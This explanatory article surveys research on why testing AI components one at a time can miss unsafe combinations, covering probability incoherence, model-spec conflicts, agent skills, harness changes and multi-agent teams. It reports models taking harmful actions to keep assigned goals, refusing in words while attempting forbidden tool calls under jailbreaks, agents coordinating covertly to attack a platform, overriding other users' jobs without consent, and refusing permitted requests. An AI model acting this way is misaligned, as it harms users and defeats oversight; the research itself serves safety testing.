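|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
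| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every reviewer applies the policy correctly to their own view of the facts. But the majority verdicts are that the product is faulty, that the warranty covers it and that no refund is due. Together these verdicts contradict the policy, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the fault is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered procedures that meet three conditions:

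- The procedure works for any set of individually consistent and complete views.
- It gives every voter the same weight.
- It decides each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, by the same rule for all propositions.

No such procedure can always answer every question consistently when the questions include two propositions and their conjunction. The table contains a proof for three voters. Under these conditions, the group's answer on a proposition can depend only on the number of votes for it. "It is faulty", "the warranty covers it" and "no refund is due" each have two votes, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. So is rejecting all three, which means holding that the product isn't faulty, that the warranty doesn't cover it and that a refund is due.

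The shop therefore has to give something up whichever way it takes the vote. It pays if it lets the reviewers vote on the two conditions and derives the verdict from the results, but not if it lets them vote only on the verdict. The reviewers' pass rates on the separate questions aren't enough to determine which procedure is better, because that also depends on how their errors coincide and on whether wrong payments or wrong refusals do more harm.

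A third option is to accept a proposition only if more than two thirds of the voters do. If the group accepts all three propositions, fewer than a third of the voters reject each one, so at least one voter accepts all three. If every voter is consistent, the three propositions therefore can't contradict each other. But this rule leaves many questions undecided, and the required majority rises with the number of conditions, to more than 80% for four conditions and a verdict.

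### Probabilities asked for separately

A single model can contradict itself too, particularly if it answers each question in a fresh session. The standard test of whether probabilities fit together comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In this test, each stated probability is the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit at those prices is called a Dutch book. The probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution fits them all, exactly when no Dutch book exists.

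Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. Four basic ranges can be combined into 14 events, and the models judged each event in a separate session.

In one case, the stated probability was 40.00% for a stock return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% for one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 3.34 points too low. A bettor who buys the two narrow bets and sells the wide one, with a third of a unit on each, gains about 0.011 units whatever the stock does.

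The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference. The models' average squared forecasting errors were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but models with similar accuracy on separate questions could differ greatly in how well their answers fitted together.

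Andrews and Sarkar ran further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. It became less coherent when they added questions that combined two stocks or two days. Adding questions can never reduce the guaranteed profit, so they also compared sets of equal size, and the model was again less coherent on sets with more logical links between the events. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also had an effect, and the largest effects came from a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" and from one expressing optimism.

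Random variation explains little of this incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions and averaging the repetitions helped only a little. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost removed the incoherence. In the previous section, putting ten hard questions in one prompt made models less accurate, but here the questions were about the same quantity, and seeing them together let the model make its answers agree.

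*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tests several rules of probability separately. In the main test, a model gives the chance that something succeeds and, in a separate prompt, the chance that it fails. The two should add up to 100%. Across 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether a student passes an exam, the average sum was 110% for GPT-5.4 and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was above 100% for 14 of the 16 models.

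Cho and Koshiyama interpret a sum above 100% as optimism. That interpretation is doubtful because a model that overestimates the chance of failure by ten points gets the same score as one that overestimates the chance of success by ten. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4 mini, one of the highest scorers, inflates both estimates.

Two other tests of five models gave very different results. The conjunction test checks that a model never gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. In English, three models never broke this rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. The dose-response test gives a model evidence that gets stronger in four steps. For example, if a student has solved one practice exam, then two, then five, then ten, the estimated chance of passing should not fall. The models' estimates moved in the wrong direction in 28% to 33% of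 comparisons. Among the three models that Cho and Koshiyama tested in ten languages, the rate ranged from 26% to 47%. Random answers would move in the wrong direction about half the time.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training teaches models to follow single-step rules more easily than to stay consistent over a sequence. Models may also avoid the conjunction error because it is famous and their training data probably includes many warnings about it. The conjunction results come from only ten sets of questions, so an observed error rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate above 10%. Even so, a model that passes the best-known test of coherence can still fail another one often.

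Small errors also accumulate over a set of alternatives. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For instance, the second sentence in a pair may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. They asked Jev about each label in a separate request: "Is it true that the label is X?" The three probabilities should have summed to 1, but they summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

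Jev looked better on pairs. When it gave probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X", their sum differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. But it gave single labels an average probability of 0.380 instead of a third, and adding the probabilities of three labels triples that excess of 0.047. Asking Jev which of the three labels applied avoided the problem, because the probabilities for the options in such a question always sum to 1.

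The comparison model, Qwen3.8-27B, erred in the opposite direction. When Li and colleagues measured the probability that its next word would be "yes", the probabilities for the three labels summed to only 0.71. By this measure, it answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities, it more often leaned toward "yes" for both. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how one extracts a probability rather than from the model's judgment.

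This can matter for safety. Suppose the refund agent answers "no" both to "does an exception apply?" and to "is it true that no exception applies?" A shop that escalates only after a "yes" to the first question will let the case through, while a shop that pays only after a "yes" to the second will stop it, even though both use the same model with the same accuracy on each question.

Asking the questions together doesn't always make the answers more coherent. Jev was just as incoherent when it received all ten of an item's questions in one request. Coherent answers can also be useless. A system that always gives each of three labels a probability of one third is perfectly coherent but provides no information about the item.

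### Choices made one at a time

Sensible choices can also add up badly when everyone knows the probabilities. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman with real money. Participants saw two decisions on the same sheet and knew that both would count:

- Choose between A, a sure gain of £2.40, and B, a 25% chance to gain £10.
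- Choose between C, a sure loss of £7.50, and D, a 75% chance to lose £10.

A is a reasonable choice for someone who prefers certainty, since it costs only 10p of expected gain. D has the same expected loss as C and offers some hope of losing nothing. But the totals show that the two choices don't go well together:

| Combination | With 25% probability | With 75% probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain £2.40 | Lose £7.60 |
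| B and C | Gain £2.50 | Lose £7.50 |

Choosing B with C is the same as choosing A with D and getting an extra 10p, so nobody who prefers more money to less should choose A with D, but 28% of participants did. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, which used small real stakes, 60% did.

Presenting the choices separately caused the mistake. When Rabin and Weizsäcker listed the four combinations, nobody in the laboratory chose A with D. In a survey of the US population with large imaginary stakes, the share choosing that pair fell from 66% to 6%. Economists call the habit of deciding each case as if it were the only one "narrow bracketing". Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that about 89% of people do it, though this assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk.

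They also proved that the problem is very general. A person's risk premium for a gamble is its expected value minus the sure amount that the person considers equally good. If adding a fixed sum to every outcome of some gamble changes the person's risk premium by more than some amount d, then there are two independent choices in which the person, deciding each one separately, gives up d and gets nothing in return.

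An invented example shows how the proof works. A person values an even chance of £0 or £10 at £4, which is £1 below its average payoff. The same person values an even chance of £100 or £110 at £104.80, only 20p below its average payoff. They therefore choose £4.10 over the smaller gamble, and the larger gamble over £104.70. Together, these choices leave them with £104.10 or £114.10. The opposite choices would have given them £104.70 or £114.70 with the same probabilities, which is 60p more in either case. They lose the 60p because they gave up 90p of average payoff to avoid the smaller gamble but refused to give up 30p to avoid the larger one.

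Deciding separately is harmless if the risk premium never changes in this way. Among people who maximize expected utility, this is true only of those with constant absolute risk aversion. For a risk-averse person, the utility of an amount x then has the form

u(x) = a − b·e^(−rx)

where b and r are positive constants. Maximizing expected utility means making the average of e^(−rx) as small as possible. If X and Y are independent gambles, then

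E[e^(−r(X + Y))] = E[e^(−rX)] × E[e^(−rY)]

where E stands for the average. A person who makes each factor as small as possible has therefore made the product as small as possible, so looking at the two choices together would change nothing. People who care only about the expected amount of money, a limiting case with no risk aversion, are also safe.

The factors separate only because the gambles are independent. Insurance is a losing bet by itself and makes sense only together with the house it covers. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that when gambles may be correlated, only risk-neutral people are safe from choosing a dominated combination.

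Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, distinguishes two easily confused errors. A narrow bracketer may understand how two risks are related but still decide on each separately. Someone with "correlation neglect" considers the total but treats the risks as independent. Showing that person the combined choices would not correct the error, because they would still misjudge how likely the combined outcomes are.

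People bracket narrowly in choices about work as well as in gambles. In *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) paid online workers to turn letters into numbers, a deliberately tedious task. Everyone in the two main groups had to decode at least 15 sequences, and the study measured how much more pay they would want for decoding 30. In one scenario, workers wanted $2.07 on average when the offer described 15 "extra" sequences, but $2.88 when it stated the total workload and pay, although the work and pay on offer were the same. Adding 15 and 15 is so easy that it is hard to argue these workers bracketed narrowly as a sensible way to save effort. Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove that separate and joint decisions always agree only if preferences are additive, a condition discussed in a later section.

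The participants in both experiments could have worked out the totals, but an agent that handles each request in a fresh session cannot. It therefore brackets narrowly whatever its preferences are, and testing each choice by itself won't reveal anything wrong.

### Principles that conflict

Developers write constitutions or model specifications, which set out the principles they want a model to follow. A model may follow every principle when testers check them one at a time, but these tests don't show what it does when two principles conflict.

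Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated such conflicts from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They sampled 150,000 of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with giving good business advice.

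Twelve models from four developers answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favored or opposed the two values. In more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models. Some divergence is expected because developers have different aims.

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked more closely at five OpenAI models, which should all follow the same published specification. Three models, including one of the five, decided by majority vote whether each answer complied with it, and an "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure.

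| Scenarios | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the conflicts | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Conflicts on which the five disagree strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Models that disagree strongly are trying different strategies, so if all of them fail, the specification itself may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found requests where helping seemed to violate a safety rule and refusing seemed to violate the instruction to assume good intentions. The specification has a different weakness in the 17.9% of cases where the models gave very different answers and it permitted all of them. When a user asked for help building a weapon for self-defense, for instance, all five models refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

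The exact percentages are uncertain, because any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Many of their disagreements were about what the specification means, which supports the claim that it is ambiguous. When all the models fail, the cause can also be a fault they share. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification requires them to present any point of view on request. Newer models have replaced these, so the results are better evidence of how hard specifications are to write than of how current models behave.

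Testing every pair of values is hardly practical, and some conflicts involve three values. It would help if testers could rank the values separately and predict the conflicts from the rankings. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tried this with an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They repeatedly asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be more severe, then used its answers to build one scale for 14 goals and another for 18 harms. The scales agreed with 99% of the model's comparisons between goals and 98% of those between harms.

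They then asked the model to choose in 252 conflicts, where it could keep a goal only by doing a particular harm. They used a simple formula in which the model is more likely to choose the harm when the goal is more important and less likely when the harm is more severe. In conflicts they had held back, the formula explained 56% of the variation, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone. So the separate rankings helped predict the model's choices but left much of its behavior unexplained.

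The unexplained part came mostly from individual goals and harms, not from particular combinations of them. When Jaipersaud and Creager estimated the weight of each goal and harm from the conflicts themselves and still added the two effects, they explained 81%. Allowing for an interaction raised this to 89%. In the earlier tests of models with ten instructions, the rule for combining the parts also worked fairly well, but measurements of the parts in isolation were the wrong inputs. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) also reports only partial success in predicting value conflicts from the internal activations of five models. Its predictions worked better for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy and failed for some other pairs.

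Even a direct test of the conflict may not be enough, because the model's choice depends on the form of its answer. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. The model took the harmful option in 48% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 74% when it had to act by calling a tool.

In another version, the model worked through a simulated mailbox. When the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to keep the goal, the model took it in 45% of runs. When the model had to work this out from messages already open, the rate fell to 25%. When it also had to find the messages, the rate was 2.8%.

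That last figure doesn't mean that the model usually refused, though it would look reassuring in a safety report. In 84% of those runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor declined it. Some of these runs may have ended in a safe alternative, and in others the model may never have reached the decision. In the rest, it took the harmful action about one time in six.

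## Can components that are each safe make an unsafe system?

Suppose the shop has one agent that can read customers' payment details and another that can email any address. Neither agent alone can leak the details, because the first cannot send them outside the company and the second has no access to confidential information. If the two can exchange messages, the first can pass the details to the second, which can email them out.

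### The smallest example

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that components that are each safe can make an unsafe system in a simple model. The model has a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule gives a system a new capability once the system has all the capabilities the rule requires. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that a system starting with A can eventually do. It consists of A and every capability gained by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. A is safe if cl(A) includes no forbidden capability.

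Let u₁ be reading the payment details, u₂ emailing outsiders, and f sending the details to outsiders, which the shop forbids. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The first two sets are safe and their union is not, which completes the proof.

A model in which every rule requires just one capability would miss this. Many diagrams of software systems work that way: an arrow from one box to another means that the first is enough to get the second. If you can reach a box from A and B together, you can trace the arrows back to a single starting point in A or in B. So cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and two safe sets always have a safe union. A diagram of this kind for the shop's system would have to leave out the leak or include an arrow from u₁ to f, which would wrongly mark the first agent as unsafe by itself. Adding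 a box for "both present" would help only if that box required two inputs at once, which these diagrams don't allow.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logic programs behave the same way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. Spera presents the contribution as applying the idea to AI agents and providing methods for auditing them. Spera also has a commercial interest, since Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and the paper states that a provisional patent covers its methods.

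One of the paper's other theorems is wrong. It states that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one (a property called submodularity). But in the three-capability example, adding u₂ to the empty set gains one capability, and adding it to {u₁} gains two. The main result doesn't depend on this theorem.

The main result shows that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, but not how often they do. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tool-using tasks, and 42.6% contained a step that needed several inputs at once. Most such steps are probably harmless, like the one in Spera's trip-planning example, where the system can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel. Spera did not count unsafe outcomes, so the 42.6% measures only how many runs contain such a step.

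Computing a closure is fast, so a developer with a complete list of rules could check any combination of components directly. But nobody has such a list for agents that can write programs, send messages and use tools in ways their developers did not plan.

### Telephones and secrets

Telephone engineers had this problem long before there were AI agents. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature as an addition to what a system does, usually with a coherent purpose. One telephone feature lets parents block calls to certain numbers, and another forwards incoming calls to a number the subscriber chooses. A child can set the forwarding to a blocked number and then call home. If the blocking feature checks only the number the child dialed, the call goes through, even though both features work as designed. Checking the number after forwarding instead isn't a general solution,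 because a subscriber who has blocked outgoing long-distance calls may still want incoming calls forwarded to a distant number.

Engineers call this feature interaction. It can also occur when two features share a signal. For example, call waiting and three-way calling both used a brief press of the hook, which could mean "switch to the other caller" or "add another person" depending on the state of the call.

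Computer security has a similar problem with guarantees of confidentiality. One such guarantee, noninterference, means roughly that nothing done by users with access to secrets affects what other users can observe. Two systems that each satisfy noninterference can fail to satisfy it when connected, a problem McCullough (1988) examined in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds if the connection has no feedback, so that nothing a system sends out can influence what it later receives. They also described a way to preserve it when there is feedback.

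Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two programs can each pass the version of noninterference that several tools enforce and still form an insecure system when they run side by side. Whether checking each part is enough therefore depends on how the parts are connected, so engineers write contracts specifying what each component may assume about the others.

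### Harmless instructions and harmful requests

Many agents use skills, which are reusable written instructions for a type of task, such as filling in a web form or recovering from a failed upload. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on five models, most of them small and open. It tested each agent on benign tasks and related harmful ones, with and without skills that had no harmful content.

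Skills raised accuracy on the benign tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, but they also raised the unsafe-action rate on the harmful requests by 10.3 points. The unsafe-action rate is the share of runs in which the agent takes at least one action that breaks the benchmark's safety rules. It rose for every model on all three benchmarks. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a cellphone. With skills, it recognized the danger but still put the phone in the microwave and started the microwave.

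Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of runs on the same harmful request, one without skills and one with them, apparently all using the model Qwen3-30B. Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them. Only 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe, so random variation can't explain most of the change. In 24 of the 50, the agent broke a rule but did not achieve the harmful goal, so a test that counted only completed harm would have missed them.

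This differs from Spera's example because one of the two parts, the request, was harmful from the start. But a developer who read the skills or tried them on legitimate tasks would have approved them all, and a test of refusals without skills would have made the agent look safer than it was. The increase doesn't show that skills made the models more willing to do harm, because the unsafe-action rate counts a run without skills as safe whether the agent refused or just didn't manage to do anything.

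The content of the skills seems to matter. The average unsafe-action rate was 43.1% without skills, 43.4% with random skills from the same collection, and 53.4% with relevant skills. Removing the step-by-step procedures from Qwen3-30B's skills lowered its rate by 8 to 19 points, depending on the benchmark. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly revised the skills using feedback only from benign tasks. Accuracy on benign tasks rose by a further 9.6 points and the unsafe-action rate by 4.9.

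Checking each action before the agent carried it out helped a great deal. The checker considered the proposed action together with the request and everything the agent had done so far, and it ended the run if it judged the action unsafe. These are the unsafe-action rates for Qwen3-30B:

| Type of task | No skills | Skills | Skills and a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 71.3% | 86.7% | 44.0% |
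| Tasks with online tools | 22.8% | 30.7% | 6.9% |
| Long computer tasks | 53.8% | 66.2% | 20.0% |

The check lowered accuracy on benign tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points, though the agents were still slightly more accurate than they had been with neither skills nor a check. But an unsafe-action rate of 44% is high.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent's words and its tool calls can also differ in safety on the same request. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, then asked them for data they were not allowed to access. Most of the requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A program recorded whether the model refused in its final message and whether it had attempted a forbidden tool call.

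Sometimes a model refused a request in its answer but also attempted the forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 runs, or about 5%, even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs without revealing personal data, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. A test of its answers alone would have passed all 266.

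The contradiction may be less stark than it sounds, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text only after the tool calls had ended. An agent that fetched patient records and then declined to reveal them would count as contradicting itself. Fetching the records was still a violation, but the agent may have switched to refusing after the call rather than refused while making it. The scoring also flagged a forbidden call in 3.8% of runs on legitimate requests, and in 14.2% of such runs for DeepSeek V3.2.

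The results also show that a safety score can depend on whether an agent acts at all. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Newer versions have replaced these models, so the method is now more interesting than the rates.

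In some runs, software written by one of the researchers blocked the forbidden calls. With the ordinary prompt, this made the system safer, since personal data appeared less often in all six models' answers, but it did not detectably change how often the models attempted the calls.

### Changes that pass one at a time

Some agents revise their own harness as they work by storing memories, rewriting prompts and skills, or adding tools. A developer can test each change before accepting it, but the test may leave out the other changes the harness accumulates. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, give an example with the same structure as Spera's. One change adds Bob to a group of authorized users, and another gives that group access to a bank account. Bob gets access to the account only if the developer accepts both changes.

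To look for such failures, they ran an agent on each request without either of two changes, with each change alone, and with both. They kept a case only if the first three runs were safe and neither change alone stopped the agent from doing its task. They then did the same for groups of three changes, requiring every smaller combination to pass. An agent that misbehaves at random could also pass three runs and fail the fourth, so they checked the agent's actions for evidence that the violation depended on combining the changes.

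| Benchmark | Cases with two changes | Unsafe together | Cases with three changes | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to test | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 18 failures with three changes are a practical version of the earlier coin-toss example, because a developer who tested every pair of changes would have found nothing wrong.

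These percentages do not measure how common such failures are in real products, and Zhang and colleagues did not design the study to do so. They used one model, Qwen3-32B. All the AgentDojo requests are variants of a single task, calculating a refund, and use the same small set of changes, so the 22 failures may be one or two interactions that appeared repeatedly.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If a harness has ten versions each of its memory, its instructions and its tools, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 ways to combine versions from at least two of the three. Each new version adds another 120. The researchers therefore built a monitor that lists groups of changes likely to interact, and checks an action only when every change in one of those groups has taken effect. It let through 3 of the 43 two-change failures while checking between 20% and 34% of actions. However,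 its checks used the benchmarks' own definitions of a violation, and a developer would seldom have such a clear definition for a real product.

### Teams of agents

When the components are agents, the group may lack a safety property that every member has. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a result that agents can each be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, without being corrigible as a group. Anderson also warns that people can divide harmful work into harmless-looking pieces, so that monitoring each agent separately fails to detect it.

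Real incidents seldom show clearly that the group was the problem. In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated through a message board that nobody had intended them to have. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson thinks the group made the individual agents' failures worse. But those agents were not safe components to begin with because, as Anderson notes, an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

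*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running on the same model, using five Claude models. Each team had a manager, which divided up the work, and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged everyone else, at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

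The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. For Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's result from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on the other task.

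Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part of the code, which is normally what a manager wants. But the teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviors, the average gap across models on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4.

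That adjustment may overstate the effect. Claude labeled the behaviors from the transcripts after the researchers told it how many sepsis cases the program had missed, though it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. Some of the gap may also reflect a different choice between two conflicting goals rather than an oversight.

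More communication did not reliably solve the problem. A group chat helped some teams on the sepsis task, but having agents review each other's work did not consistently help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came from making one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both changes, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, they did so with every model except Opus 4.6, for which the changes closed only part of the gap.

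Those agents shared a goal, but agents that work for different people may not. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for three settings. Agents in the teams could message each other. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best achievable. The third shows how often the agents booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they had displaced.

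| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Most of these are failures of capability, and some had simple causes. For example, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents did something during the run when four users shared the computing budget, compared with 10% when sixteen users shared it.

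GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without those users' consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to a Claude model that judged consent. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so choosing a model by the group's total output could favor the agents that treated other users worst.

The coordinator had an advantage because it received every user's request, while a team's agents had to exchange information. But this doesn't explain the whole difference. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5's clinic team failed to book the patient in time, the agent handling the case already had all the facts 57% of the time. More specific instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the Opus 5 teams' success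 rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's.

In a fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or made a group booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored that request about twice as often as the teams did. The request was almost always sent to the agent that completed the order, but it reached that agent's context before the agent committed in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's teams then honored the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

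## When is checking the parts provably enough?

The failures in the last two sections came from parts that affected each other in ways their separate tests did not cover. Testing the parts is enough if something rules out or limits such effects. Guarantees of this exist for effects that add up, for faults that depend on only a few conditions at once, and for components that each meet explicit requirements the others rely on. All of these guarantees rest on premises that separate tests can seldom confirm.

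### Effects that add

Suppose the refund agent misjudges 2% of requests in ordinary conditions, 5% when the customer is insistent, and 4% when the session is already long. If the effects add, insistence costs 3 points and length costs 2, so the agent should misjudge 2 + 3 + 2 = 7% of requests from insistent customers in long sessions. Writing f for the error rate, with 1 or 0 for whether each factor is present, additivity means

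f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0)

If the shop tries the combination and finds an error rate of 30%, the interaction is 30 − 7 = 23 points.

Ten factors with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If the factors' effects add, testing the baseline and the 20 combinations that differ from it in one factor is enough to determine the results for all the others. However, none of those 21 tests could reveal the 23-point interaction, because none changes two factors at once.

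Whether effects add also depends on the scale. Suppose the error rate starts at 2%, insistence multiplies it by 2.5, and length doubles it. Adding the two increases gives a predicted rate of 7%, and multiplying the two factors gives 10%. An observed rate of 10% would then be an interaction only on the additive scale, while 30% would be far above both predictions. The product baseline assumes additivity on a third scale, the logarithm of the success rate, because multiplying the stages' success rates is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

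Additivity can also let a model handle combinations that its training data left out. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures of two balls at various heights, leaving out every picture with both balls in the upper half. A network that had to draw each ball separately and add the two images could draw both balls in the upper half, while a network without this structure could not. The "Cartesian product" in the title is the set of all pairings of the positions that each ball took in training.

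Lachapelle and colleagues proved that such a network gets all these pairings right if it reproduces the training pictures exactly and several other conditions hold:

- The real pictures are also sums of one image per object.
- Each picture corresponds to exactly one arrangement of the objects, and changes smoothly with it.
- The pictures depend on the positions in a sufficiently nonlinear way, as otherwise the network could mix up the two objects' positions without any error showing.
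- The training arrangements form one connected region.
- Each object's own image is different in every position.

The first condition fails when one ball passes in front of the other, because the hidden part is missing from the picture. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore removed such pictures from the dataset in which the balls could also move sideways. Similarly, one judgment can keep an agent from making another. If it decides that a claim is fraudulent, it may never look at the date, so the effect of a misleading date depends on whether the claim looks fraudulent.

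Lachapelle and colleagues also point out that separating the factors internally is not enough. A network can represent the two balls separately and get every training picture right, but still draw new pairings wrongly if nothing restricts how it combines them. So finding separate internal representations of "late" and "faulty" in a language model would not show that it can handle a late claim for a faulty product.

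Tests of single factors can sometimes reveal an interaction. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, let the outcome depend on separate effects plus a curve:

outcome = separate effects + g(weighted sum of the factors + noise)

Suppose two drugs each raise the stress on a cell by one unit. Damage is a curved function of stress, and stress also varies by chance. A cell that gets one drug and one more unit of stress by chance shows the same damage as an average cell that gets both drugs. The spread of results under single drugs therefore contains information about the combination that the averages do not.

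The theorem requires that the noise acts inside the curve, has unlimited range and pushes the outcome in a consistent direction. The curve must also come from a particular family, which excludes ordinary polynomials. If there are several interactions, each must involve a different set of factors, and the noise must enter each in a distinctly different way. Without that last condition, two models in which different factors interact can fit the single-factor data equally well.

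Šola and colleagues tested the method on two collections of cancer-drug experiments. In the first, they used 11,856 measurements of single drugs to predict 358,560 measurements of combinations. The method's mean squared error was 1.05, compared with 1.68 for a purely additive network. In the second, the additive network did better, with an error of 0.73 against the method's 0.82. Errors are in units of the variance of the single-drug results, so even the better predictions were typically off by about 0.9 to 1 standard deviation. The software does not enforce all of the theorem's assumptions, and choosing between the two methods required the combination data.

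The method is of little use with a pass-or-fail test, because the pass rate alone determines how much the results vary. A developer would need a graded outcome, such as a score for each response.

### Faults that need only a few conditions

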